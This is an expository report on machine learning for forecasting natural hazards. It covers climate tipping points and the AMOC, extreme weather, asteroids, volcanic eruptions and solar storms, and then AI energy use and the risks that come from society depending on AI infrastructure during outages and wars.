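| 0.04 | 0.4 | 5 times | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 10 times | 0.82 |

These signs can lead to both missed warnings and false alarms. A single large shock, or a change in conditions too fast for the system to follow, can tip a system with no slowing down beforehand. Variance can also rise because the weather has become stormier or scientists have changed their instruments.

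### Networks trained on simulated tipping points

Variance and autocorrelation can indicate that a threshold is near, but not what lies beyond it. Bury, Sujith and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points*, trained a neural network to predict both. Too few real tipping points exist to train on, so they simulated large numbers of randomly generated equations under changing conditions. This works because, close to a threshold, very different systems behave like one of a few simple equations, such as the one above. The network learned to distinguish three kinds of approaching transition from each other and from systems that weren't approaching one.

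Bury and colleagues then tested the network on 268 real and simulated records from ecology, epidemiology, climate science and experiments on heat-driven sound. The climate records included abrupt shifts in the distant past. The network detected more approaching transitions than variance and autocorrelation did, and raised fewer false alarms. It could also often predict the kind of transition, which indicates, for example, whether the new state will be steady or oscillate.

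The result is promising, but the climate part of the test is small because researchers have good records of only a handful of ancient climate shifts. They chose those records because a shift had occurred, so they had to measure false alarms largely on artificial data. Nobody knows how often the network would raise an alarm about a part of the climate that was in no danger of tipping.

Later work has extended the method. Dylewsky, Lenton and colleagues (2023), in *Universal early warning signals of phase transitions in climate systems*, trained a network on a standard physical model of magnetism and applied it to climate data that vary from place to place. Zhuge, Li and Chen (2025), in *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points*, try to predict when the transition will happen, and their method can use readings taken at irregular intervals. Records of ancient climates are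 usually irregular because layers of ice and sediment rarely form at an even rate. Two recent papers, *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) and *Memory operator ensembles indicate proximity to criticality in simulated AMOC transitions* (2026), deal with the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC). Methods like these must rely on simulations because no instrument has recorded a collapse.

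### Dating a collapse of the Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) carries warm surface water north, where it cools, sinks and flows back at depth. Warming and Greenland meltwater make the surface water lighter, which could stop it from sinking. A collapse would cool north-western Europe and shift tropical rain belts.

*Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, published in 2023 by Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen of the University of Copenhagen, estimated that the circulation would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% range from 2025 to 2095. The Ditlevsens used statistics rather than machine learning. Because direct measurements across the Atlantic go back only to 2004, they used sea surface temperatures south of Greenland since 1870 as a substitute. They found rising variance and autocorrelation,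 fitted a model much like the equation above, and extended the trend to the point where the recovery rate would reach zero.

Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues replied in 2024 that the uncertainties are too large to date a collapse this way. The calculation assumes that the circulation behaves like the simple equation, that conditions will keep changing at a steady pace, and that the temperature of one patch of ocean represents the whole circulation. Ships also took few temperature readings in the nineteenth century, and scientists filled the gaps with estimates, which can change the variance. When Ben-Yami and colleagues varied the data and assumptions, the estimated date ranged from 2050 to 8065.

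An invented example shows how small errors can have such large effects. In the one-variable model, the square of the recovery rate falls in a straight line if conditions worsen steadily. Suppose it is estimated to have fallen from 1.0 to 0.6 over 150 years. At that pace it would reach zero 225 years later, but if it really fell from 0.9 to 0.7, it would reach zero after 525 years.

Climate models haven't settled the dispute. In 2024 van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra simulated a full collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation in a detailed model and found a physical warning sign in the flow of fresh water in the South Atlantic. Data on the present ocean suggested to them that the circulation is moving towards a tipping point, but they gave no date. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, found that the circulation weakened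 but continued in 34 models, because winds around Antarctica kept drawing deep water to the surface. When researchers at NASA's Goddard Institute ran one model several times with the same emissions, the circulation shut down in some runs and recovered in others. If the real ocean behaves this way, even a perfect method could give only the probability of a shutdown.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change said in 2021, with medium confidence, that the Atlantic overturning circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100, though most researchers expect it to weaken. Ben-Yami and colleagues' objections to the Ditlevsens' statistics apply equally to a neural network, since it would use the same temperature record.

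### Forecasting weather without a precedent

AI weather models are a better test of whether machine learning can predict events more extreme than any in its training data, because extreme weather happens every year. Most of these models are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained the AI weather model FourCastNet without tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, then tested it on 20 storms of Category 5, the strongest class. It forecast ordinary weather as well as before, but it predicted that the storms would weaken or level off at around Category 3, and its output gave no sign that anything was wrong. Versions trained without the strong storms of only one ocean forecast that ocean's strong storms much better, apparently because they had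 learned from similar storms in other oceans.

Dubai's flood of April 2024 fits the same pattern. About 60 mm of rain fell around the city in 12 hours, while the maximum for the area in the training data was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examined three AI models, two of which forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. The researchers think the models learned from similar storms that had brought as much rain elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, and found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from Dubai's own weaker storms.

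Researchers disagree about how well AI models forecast record heat. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the leading physics-based model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, forecast record heat, cold and wind better than AI models at almost every lead time. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record.

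Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) reply in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that this comparison was unfair. The AI models it tested give a single forecast and are trained to minimize squared error, so they predict the average of the possible outcomes. If 36°C and 40°C are equally likely, the best forecast by that measure is 38°C, which is too low if the temperature reaches a record 40°C. A single run of a physics-based model gives one possible outcome, which may well be 40°C.

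Wessel and colleagues therefore compared systems that produce many forecasts at once. In 2022, between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every one of the European Centre's forecasts, compared with 9–17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. The gap was smaller when measured against weather station readings (62–63% compared with 50–52%). A standard statistical correction lowered the European Centre's figure to 9–16%, though the AI models still did better on most measures of overall accuracy. The study covers only one year and one variable, and the ranking sometimes changed when ERA5 was the reference.

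*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts for 41 tropical cyclones from 2025. The same Google model predicted the position better than the European Centre's system in about 90% of the storms, but it underestimated the strongest winds. More specialized training may correct this. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, by the developers of WeatherNext Cyclones, reports that their model, which also learns from a database of past cyclones, predicts storm strength better than specialized regional models.

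Wessel and colleagues probably have the better argument about heat, but their result is little evidence about tipping points. The records in their study were for a particular place, month and hour, so a model could have learned from hotter weather elsewhere. A collapse of the Atlantic circulation would have no equivalent anywhere in the modern record, and in the cyclone experiment, AI was weakest when it had no equivalent to learn from. Training on simulated collapses avoids this problem only if the simulations are realistic.

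### Britain's tipping-point programme

Better measurements may therefore help more than better algorithms. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body, is paying for both through *Forecasting Tipping Points*. It has raised the programme's budget from £81 million to £114 million and wants a basic working warning system by 2030.

The programme began with two targets, the Greenland ice sheet and the subpolar gyre, a system of rotating currents in the North Atlantic. It now concentrates on the gyre, which is part of the wider Atlantic circulation. ARIA thinks the gyre could tip within decades. Teams plan to put cheap sensors in the ocean and feed the readings into physical and AI models. ARIA (2025) describes early projects, including monitoring stations on the east coast of Greenland and work at the University of Exeter that combines AI with theory. ARIA is still inviting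 proposals for the second phase, so there is no finished system to judge. By 2030 the new sensors will have produced only a few years of readings, but the circulation varies naturally over decades.

### Electricity, emissions and possible savings

The electricity AI uses is easier to estimate. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was about 1.5% of the world's electricity. Data centres' electricity use grew by 17% that year, and use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%, while global electricity demand grew by 3%. The totals for all data centres include work other than AI, such as storing files and streaming video.

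The energy needed for each AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. Total energy use is still rising because more people use AI, and making videos or running AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

| Quantity | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
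| Electricity used by data centres, 2025 | 485 TWh | Estimate for a past year; companies don't report their use systematically |
| Electricity used by data centres, 2030 | 950 TWh | Projection |
| Emissions from data centres, 2035 | About 350 million tonnes a year | Projection |
| Energy that AI could save by 2035 | 13 exajoules, or 3% of final energy use | Calculation from documented uses, if barriers to adoption fall |
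| Extra energy demand from AI-driven economic growth, 2035 | 1–4% | Economic model |

Only the first row describes something that has already happened, and that figure is partly an estimate. The IEA has asked technology companies to disclose more. The savings would come from uses such as running factories more efficiently. Individual companies can measure what they save, but nobody has measured the total. Emissions from AI-driven economic growth could also cancel the savings, since the two estimates are about the same size.

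Estimates of avoided emissions are just as hypothetical. In its April 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the IEA calculated that wide adoption of existing AI applications could cut emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, four times what it expects data centres to emit. Nicholas Stern and colleagues put the possible reduction at 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by then, from uses in electricity, food and transport. Both figures assume that people use AI to cut emissions, but oil companies can also use it to find and extract more oil. The IEA says the net effect depends on how people use AI.

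Neither effect would change global temperature much. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's central estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C. Emitting 350 million tonnes a year for a century would therefore add about 0.016°C, and avoiding 1.4 billion tonnes a year over the same period would prevent about 0.06°C. These estimates would be far too low if AI made the economy grow several times faster than it does now and fossil fuels supplied the extra energy.

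### What a warning is worth

By the time the signs of a collapse of the Atlantic circulation are clear, it may be too late to prevent one, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. A warning could still help governments prepare by storing food, developing crops for a colder Europe and planning for the loss of monsoon rains. In 2025 Iceland classed a possible collapse as a threat to national security, although researchers had not agreed on when it might happen. But a forecast of collapse in a particular year could do harm if no collapse came that year and people stopped heeding warnings.

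On Ord's figures, even a very good warning system would make little difference to total existential risk, since he put the risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000 over the century and the total at 1 in 6. If tipping points accounted for half of the climate risk, the system gave timely warning of half of them, and governments acted successfully on half of the warnings, it would lower existential risk by 1 in 8,000. The main reason to build such a system is to protect the many people whom a disaster short of extinction would kill or impoverish.

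## Machine learning for asteroids, volcanic eruptions and space weather

Natural hazards probably account for very little of the total existential risk, but researchers can check their predictions about the smaller events, because asteroids fly past, volcanoes erupt and the Sun flares frequently. The events that could end civilization are too rare for such checks.

### Linking dots into orbits

An asteroid about 10 km wide wiped out most dinosaurs 66 million years ago, and one only a kilometre wide could darken the sky enough to ruin harvests worldwide. Astronomers have found roughly 95% of the near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre wide, but a far smaller share of those over 140 m, which could devastate a region. The Space.com article *The powerful new Rubin Observatory just found 11,000 new asteroids* reports that 40% of "larger" near-Earth objects are known, a term that usually means those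 over 140 m.

In a telescope image, an asteroid looks like a faint star, and only its movement distinguishes it. *The LSST Science Pipelines Software* (2026) describes how the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile finds new asteroids. Software first joins detections from the same night into short tracks called tracklets. It then links tracklets from different nights and keeps the combinations that fit a possible orbit around the Sun.

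The second step is the hardest, because a tracklet shows an object's direction and its motion across the sky but not its distance. Rubin's linking algorithm, HelioLinC3D, starts with a guess of the object's distance from the Sun and how fast that distance is changing. Combined with this guess, each tracklet gives a complete orbit, from which the algorithm calculates where the object would be on a common date. If the guess is right, tracklets of the same asteroid end up close together. The algorithm repeats this for many guesses. For Rubin's first data release, astronomers accepted a candidate only if it had tracklets on at least three nights, according to *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Data Preview 1* (2026).

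This method can find asteroids that older software misses. The ATLAS survey, which looks for objects about to hit the Earth, normally needed four detections in one night. In September 2022 it photographed an asteroid about 180 m wide three times a night on four nights, but its software did not report it. HelioLinC3D found the asteroid, now called 2022 SF289, in the same images during a 2023 test. The asteroid's orbit comes closer to the Earth's orbit than the Moon is to the Earth, but it poses no danger in the foreseeable future. *A Well-Characterized Survey for Centaurs in Pan-STARRS1* (2024) used an earlier version of HelioLinC3D to find nine distant objects that another survey's software had missed. That version also produced about a billion candidate groups of detections, most of them spurious, and the filters used to remove them may have discarded real objects too.

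*THOR* (Moeyens, Jurić and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm that finds asteroids without tracklets. The algorithm chooses a test orbit and plots every detection relative to an imaginary object moving along it. Real asteroids on similar orbits then trace nearly straight lines, which are easy to search for. In real survey data, THOR recovered 97.4% of the known objects it could have found, along with 10 that were probably new. *From Data to Software to Science with the Rubin Observatory LSST* (2022) reports that, as of 2022, THOR worked for the main asteroid belt and more distant objects but not for near-Earth ones, and that it needed much more computing power than tracklet-based methods.

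HelioLinC3D and THOR are conventional algorithms that use geometry and the laws of motion and learn nothing from examples, although news reports often credit these discoveries to AI. Machine learning has had a smaller role, mainly in deciding which marks in an image are real. *DeepStreaks* (Duev et al., 2019) trained neural networks to recognize the streaks that fast near-Earth asteroids leave in images from a Californian survey. The system caught 96–98% of real streaks with a false positive rate below 1%, and cut the time people spent checking images from several hours a day to less than ten minutes.

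The Rubin Observatory's early results are due mostly to its 8.4-metre mirror and large camera. In April 2026 it announced more than 11,000 new asteroids from about a million observations made over six weeks. All the world's observatories had previously found about 20,000 a year (Discover Magazine, *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Recently Spotted Around 11,000 Asteroids*). Only 33 of the new asteroids were near-Earth objects. The largest of the 33 was about 500 m wide, and none threatens the Earth (Williams, 2026, *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory has Discovered 11,000 New Asteroids*). Astronomers expect Rubin's ten-year survey to raise the known share of larger near-Earth objects from 40% to 70%.

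### The rise and fall of 2024 YR4

ATLAS discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, and automated systems soon calculated a small chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. The asteroid reached level 3 on the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance of an impact with its likely damage. No asteroid had been rated above 2 since Apophis in 2004. NASA's estimates come from its *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), and the other details come mostly from *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* by Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026).

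| Date in 2025 | NASA's estimated chance of hitting the Earth | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Late January | Above 1% | The International Asteroid Warning Network issues its first official impact warning |
| Early February | 2.3% | Telescopes about 2 m wide follow the fading asteroid |
| 18 February | 3.1% | Observations resume after a week of bright moonlight |
| 19 February | 1.5% | New data from much larger telescopes arrive |
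| 20 February | 0.28% | More observations from the previous night |
| 24 February | 0.004% | The network closes the alert |

It is normal for an asteroid's impact probability to rise and then suddenly fall, as ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) explains. Suppose that the asteroid's possible positions on the day form a line a million kilometres long, all equally likely. The Earth is about 13,000 km wide, so if it lies on the line, the chance of an impact is 1.3%. If better observations shorten the line to 420,000 km and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%. Once the line no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to zero. The peak of 3.1% was therefore not a mistake, and about 97 of every hundred asteroids with that probability should miss.

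A small chance remained that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon, and by June 2025 that chance had risen to 4.3% (Strickland, 2026, *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon*). The James Webb Space Telescope found the asteroid again in February 2026. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) calculates that it will pass about 22,900 km from the Moon, and rules out any impact with the Earth for a century.

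Large telescopes resolved the 2024 YR4 alert, but better software might have done so sooner by searching old images. The alarm over Apophis ended within days because astronomers found the asteroid in images taken three months before its discovery. *2024 YR4* (2026) reports that 2024 YR4 probably appears in images from 2016, but the paper was published long after the alert ended. An image that old constrains an orbit much more tightly than a few more weeks of observations.

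Asteroid impacts are also the only one of the three hazards that people might be able to prevent. In 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 m wide, and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour. Changing an asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second ten years before impact would move it more than 3,000 km off its original course, and usually several times further as the change in its orbital period adds up. The same push a month before impact would move it only about 26 km.

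Deflection requires early discovery, though a few days' notice would be enough to evacuate a city. *Linking Sky-plane Observations of Moving Objects* (2023) suggests that with better linking software, the ATLAS survey could take fewer but longer exposures and detect a 30 m asteroid six days away instead of three. For larger objects, the next big improvement will probably come from NASA's NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that will launch no earlier than September 2027. It will detect the heat of dark asteroids that reflect too little sunlight for ordinary telescopes to see.

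### Forecasting eruptions at Whakaari

A volcanic supereruption, which throws out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, could threaten civilization. Its sulphur would form a haze that could cool the planet for years. Volcanologists look for warning signs of eruptions with seismometers, gas sensors, and instruments that measure how the ground swells and tilts.

Machine learning has done best on much smaller eruptions. On 9 December 2019, 47 tourists and guides were on Whakaari, a volcanic island in New Zealand, when it erupted and killed nearly half of them. Experts had estimated an 8–14% chance of an eruption in the four weeks from 2 December. In *Automatic precursor recognition and real-time forecasting of sudden explosive volcanic eruptions* (2020), Dempsey, Cronin and colleagues examined whether a computer could have given a more precise warning using data from the island's single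 seismic station.

The researchers divided nine years of recordings into overlapping 48-hour windows and calculated 706 properties of each, such as its average strength and the rhythm of its tremors. They used statistical tests to find the properties that differed before eruptions. They trained 100 decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions, to predict whether an eruption would follow within 48 hours. The system raised an alert if at least 80 trees predicted one.

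The researchers tested the system on past eruptions, a method called hindcasting. They hid the months around each eruptive period, trained the system on the rest of the data and checked whether it would have given a warning. It would have warned of five of the seven eruptions, including the one in 2019, with 17 hours' notice. Only five of its 58 alerts contained an eruption, so the chance of an eruption during any given alert was about 9%. Closing the island during every alert would have kept visitors away for about a month a year. A stricter threshold cut the number of alerts to 26 but missed another eruption.

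These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the alert threshold after seeing the eruptions. Some hidden eruptions also came before the training data, which could never happen in practice. Trained only on earlier data, the system still anticipated the eruptions of October 2013 and December 2019, but not the one in August 2013. Dempsey and colleagues also showed how misleading a hindcast can be by tuning a simple rule, based on two measurements, on all nine years and testing it on the same data. The rule raised 12 alerts and caught six of the seven eruptions, but they expected it to do very poorly on future ones.

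### How much machine learning adds, and what false alarms cost

A fair test of machine learning for eruption forecasting compares it with the volume of seismic noise, which volcanologists can read without AI. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison at three volcanoes. Each score below is the probability that a method rates a random period before an eruption as more dangerous than a random quiet period, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

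| Volcano | Seismic noise alone | Model trained on that volcano | Model trained on several other volcanoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whakaari, New Zealand | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Copahue, Chile and Argentina | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Bezymianny, Russia | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.69 |

Training models on data from several volcanoes helped at Whakaari and Copahue, probably because each volcano has only five or six recorded eruptions to learn from. At Bezymianny, this approach did no better than the noise level.

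Ardid and colleagues argue that frequent false alarms can still be worthwhile. For Whakaari, they assume that a false alarm costs $0.5 million and that one missed eruption in five causes a catastrophe costing $20 million. A missed eruption therefore costs $4 million on average, as much as eight false alarms. On these assumptions, the 2020 system's 53 false alarms would have cost $26.5 million, more than the expected saving of $20 million from catching five eruptions. But the assumed cost of a catastrophe is well below the roughly $59 million that the 22 deaths in 2019 alone come to at New Zealand's official value of about $2.7 million per life. Ardid and colleagues' newer forecasts cut total costs at Whakaari by more than 30%.

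An eruption at Ontake in Japan killed 63 people in 2014. Researchers calculate that forecasts could have cut losses by about 90%, but with 40 false alarms. This assumes that hikers would still have obeyed a warning after 40 false ones. The estimate is also based on a single eruption, so it provides little evidence of how well the method would work at the next one.

Most volcanoes have few instruments on the ground, but radar satellites can measure how their surface rises or sinks between two passes. Biggs and colleagues (2014) found that 25 of the 54 volcanoes seen to deform over 18 years also erupted, which makes deformation an imperfect warning sign. Satellites now produce too many images for people to check, so Anantrasirichai and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to search more than 30,000 radar images of over 900 volcanoes. It selected about 100 for an expert to inspect, at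 least 39 of which showed real deformation. The network could still miss slow or slight swelling.

### Why no model can train on a supereruption

The last known supereruption happened at Taupō in New Zealand about 25,000 years ago, long before anyone could record its tremors. Dempsey and colleagues' system missed Whakaari's 2016 eruption because trapped water exploded without the usual supply of hot fluid from below, which meant the usual tremors were absent. If a model trained on years of data from one volcano can miss an unfamiliar kind of eruption there, nobody should rely on it to forecast a supereruption, which would be thousands of times larger.

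Sharing data between volcanoes is of limited help. *Seismic precursors to the Whakaari 2019 phreatic eruption* found common patterns before 18 eruptions at six volcanoes, and a later model in *Ergodic seismic precursors and transfer learning for short term eruption forecasting* produced a rising signal before the 2016 eruption. All these eruptions were explosions at ordinary volcanoes. *Deep Learning Forecasts Caldera Collapse Events at Kilauea Volcano* (2024) reports that deep learning could time the repeated collapses of Kīlauea's crater in 2018 to within a few hours, but this was also in hindsight, and the collapses happened dozens of times in one summer.

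A supereruption may give clearer warning than a small eruption. The review *Understanding and forecasting sudden explosive eruptions* says that large explosive eruptions commonly follow clear signs of unrest, while small ones may give none. But it is hard to tell which unrest will end in disaster. At Campi Flegrei, a huge volcanic crater near Naples, the ground rose about 1.8 m between 1982 and 1984 without an eruption following. Because no supereruption has been recorded, researchers can't measure how often such signs would be false alarms.

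No one could stop a supereruption. Governments could evacuate the surrounding region, but most of the danger to civilization would come from failed harvests far away. A warning would reduce that danger only if countries used the time to store food or prepare to grow it with less sunlight.

### Solar flares and geomagnetic storms

A solar storm begins when the Sun throws out a cloud of magnetized gas. If the cloud hits the Earth, it disturbs the planet's magnetic field and drives electric currents through long power lines, which can trip safety equipment and damage transformers. In March 1989 a storm cut off power to about six million people in Quebec for nine hours. The Carrington event of 1859, the most intense well-documented storm, was probably much stronger. A repeat could cause long blackouts over large areas and interrupt AI services, but it would not kill people directly. Ord's table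 has no separate estimate for solar storms.

NASA and IBM's Surya is the best-known AI model of the Sun. In *Surya*, Roy, Schmude and colleagues (2025) describe training the model on images from NASA's Solar Dynamics Observatory, a satellite that has observed the Sun since 2010. Surya receives two sets of images taken an hour apart and predicts the next set. The researchers then adapted it to other tasks, including predicting whether a strong flare (a burst of radiation) will occur in the next 24 hours.

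Roy and colleagues measured Surya's flare forecasts with the True Skill Statistic, which is the share of flares correctly predicted minus the share of quiet periods wrongly predicted to have flares. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one with no skill scores 0. Surya scored 0.436, compared with 0.358 and 0.018 for two older kinds of neural network. This result and the paper's other scores imply that Surya predicted about 45% of the periods with strong flares and raised false alarms in about 2% of the others. Roy and colleagues call the flare models proofs of concept that aren't ready for operational use.

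Surya also predicted the speed of the solar wind, the stream of particles from the Sun, four days ahead. Its typical error was 76 km per second, compared with 89 for a forecast that repeated the speed from 27 days earlier, about one rotation of the Sun. Some models that also used recent wind measurements had lower errors, from 61 to 71 km per second, although the studies covered different periods.

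Grid operators most need to know how the cloud will affect the Earth, which neither forecast covers. A flare's radiation mainly disrupts radio. The cloud is what damages grids, and it may not accompany the flare or may miss the Earth. Its effect also depends on the direction of its magnetic field, which scientists can't measure reliably until the cloud reaches spacecraft about 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth. A cloud travelling at 800 km per second arrives about half an hour later. Upendran and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on measurements from that point to predict magnetic disturbances around the world 30 minutes ahead. The network runs in under a second and matched or outperformed existing methods in two past storms.

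With even half an hour's warning, operators can reduce the load on vulnerable transformers, start reserve generators and bring lines back from maintenance. During the geomagnetic storm of May 2024, the strongest in about two decades, New Zealand's grid operator switched off some lines as a precaution, and no country suffered a major blackout. A day's warning would allow more preparation, but false alarms would cost more because utilities would change their plans each time.

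Rare extremes are also a problem for models of space weather. Surya was trained on images of the Sun from 2011 to 2019, when no storm on the scale of the Carrington event struck the Earth. In July 2012, a cloud of solar material that might have caused such a storm crossed the Earth's orbit but missed the planet. Researchers can learn something about the worst storms from extreme eruptions that miss the Earth.

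### A halved asteroid risk against a slightly lower pandemic risk

Ord's estimates allow a simple comparison of what better tools might be worth over the next century.

| Improvement | Ord's estimate of the risk | Reduction in existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the risk from asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| Halve the risk from supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
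| Cut the risk from engineered pandemics by 1% | 1 in 30 | 1 in 3,000 |

By Ord's estimates, cutting the risk from engineered pandemics by 1% would reduce total existential risk about 667 times as much as halving the asteroid risk. Even if he overestimated the pandemic risk a hundredfold, the 1% cut would still reduce total risk more than six times as much. On his original estimates, an AI system that halved the asteroid risk would increase total existential risk if it also raised the risk from engineered pandemics by more than 0.0015%.

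Cost could change the ranking only if asteroid tools were extremely cheap. If a 1% cut in pandemic risk cost $1 billion, halving the asteroid risk would have to cost less than $1.5 million to be better value. Some software projects cost less than that, but NEO Surveyor costs more than $1 billion. Its cost is easier to justify as a way to protect cities and regions from smaller asteroids.

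## Outages, and what dependence on AI does when another catastrophe strikes

A severe solar storm could cut off the electricity that AI systems need. A war could destroy their data centres, and a pandemic could keep maintenance workers at home. The more a society relies on AI for food, power, medicine and government, the more harm such a disaster would do. Dependence mainly affects whether the response to a disaster fails and whether civilization recovers. If dependence made a failed response a fifth more likely, and nothing else changed, it would raise the existential risk from each of these disasters by a fifth.

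Dependence on AI can do harm in three ways. Organizations may lose a service they need, their staff may have lost the skill to do the work themselves, and many organizations may fail together because they share a supplier or an AI model. There is little direct evidence of these harms from AI, so the best guide is past failures of the computers and networks it runs on.

| Failure | Scale | Duration | Recovery |
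|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | More than 8.5 million Windows machines | Several days | Technicians repaired the machines by hand |
| Virginia data centres leave the grid, July 2024 | About 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand | Hours | Staff reconnected most of them by hand |
| Amazon Web Services, October 2025 | Thousands of websites and apps | About 14.5 hours | Engineers fixed the fault and restarted other systems |
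| Strikes on Amazon data centres, from March 2026 | Sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain | More than six months | Most customers in Bahrain moved their work elsewhere |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Businesses and government agencies in several countries | More than 12 hours | Microsoft installed software fixes |

### Software and cloud failures

CrowdStrike makes security software for large organizations. Fortune's *CrowdStrike blames ‘undetected error’ for outage that grounded thousands of flights* (2024) reports that a bug let the company send bad data to its customers' computers, which crashed and couldn't restart. Microsoft estimated that less than 1% of Windows machines failed, but many of those that did were used for essential work. Hospitals cancelled operations and some emergency call centres were down for hours, according to Communications of the ACM. Airline staff had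 to check passengers in by hand, and Delta cancelled more than 4,600 flights in three days, ASIS International reports.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but that didn't help machines that had already crashed. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The biggest-ever global outage* found repairs still under way four days later, and *CrowdStrike Cyber-Case* says the full repair took less than a week. Apple and Linux computers kept working. CrowdStrike has since promised to send updates to customers in stages, so that an error reaches fewer of them before somebody notices. An AI company that updated a model for all its customers at once would run the same risk.

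The October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computers to other companies, began in a system that keeps internet addresses up to date. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that two copies of a program were updating the address of an important database. One had fallen behind and replaced the new address with an old one. The other then deleted the old address as obsolete, which left the record blank. The automation couldn't repair the record, so engineers did, and customers could reach the database again in less than three hours.

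The other services took almost twelve more hours to recover. So many servers tried to reconnect that the system managing them stalled, and AWS had no established procedure for restarting it. Automatic checks then wrongly marked healthy machines as faulty and removed them from service, until engineers turned off the automatic removal. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* notes that the technology site The Register blamed the slow recovery on the departure of experienced staff, but AWS's summary doesn't discuss this.

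The Microsoft outage affected Copilot, the company's AI assistant, but most of the harm described in Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* came from the loss of email. British police forces couldn't receive online crime reports, and pharmacists warned of delayed prescriptions. The outage is therefore poor evidence of the effects of losing only an AI service.

Such failures may be getting more common. The same article cites a tracker that counted 18 major outages at four large providers between January and 10 November 2026, a rate of about 21 a year. It had counted 44 in the previous six years, or about seven a year, though some of the increase may come from better recording.

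### Virginia's data centres and the grid

Data centres use only a small share of the world's electricity, but many of them are in northern Virginia. On 10 July 2024, a surge protector failed on a high-voltage line there. The line's controls repeatedly tried to restore it, and the voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds. Many data centres switch to their own generators after three such dips within about a minute, and stay on them until somebody reconnects them to the grid. About 1,260 MW of demand therefore stayed off the grid for hours, according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, the official review by North America's grid reliability body.

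A sudden loss of demand is a problem because it leaves power stations producing too much, which raises the grid's voltage and frequency. Operators brought the voltage back to normal, and NERC concluded that it had never risen enough to threaten reliability. Data Center Dynamics' headline, *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts*, goes further than that finding supports.

A larger disconnection on 22 July 2026 removed about 3,800 MW of demand from the network of PJM, the regional grid operator, or nearly 4% of its total at the time. Nearly 3,000 MW disconnected first, and the resulting rise in voltage caused a second group of data centres to disconnect. Operators restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes. In *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), PJM attributes the event to how data centres respond to brief voltage changes. Federal regulators had ordered new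 standards for data centres six days before the event, but PJM doesn't expect rules on staying connected during such changes until 2027.

The data centres had backup power, so we can learn little from these events about losing AI services. But they show that equipment designed to protect computers can strain the grid that homes and hospitals share. A solar storm could disturb many power lines at once, which would make a sudden loss of demand much harder for operators to absorb.

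### When a war destroys the data centres

The March 2026 AWS outage comes closest to the situation in the dependence argument, because a war caused it. Iranian drones hit two AWS sites in the Emirates, and another strike damaged one in Bahrain. AWS divides each region into zones that can take over from one another. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the attack disabled two of the three Emirati zones at once, so the usual backup plans failed.

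*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the outages affected banking, payments and delivery apps. An Iranian news agency said Iran had attacked the Bahrain site because the site supported enemy military and intelligence work. The US military does use Amazon Web Services (AWS), partly to run Anthropic's Claude for intelligence, although AWS wouldn't comment on the Iranian claim. If armed forces and banks share data centres, the military value of AI can make civilian services a target.

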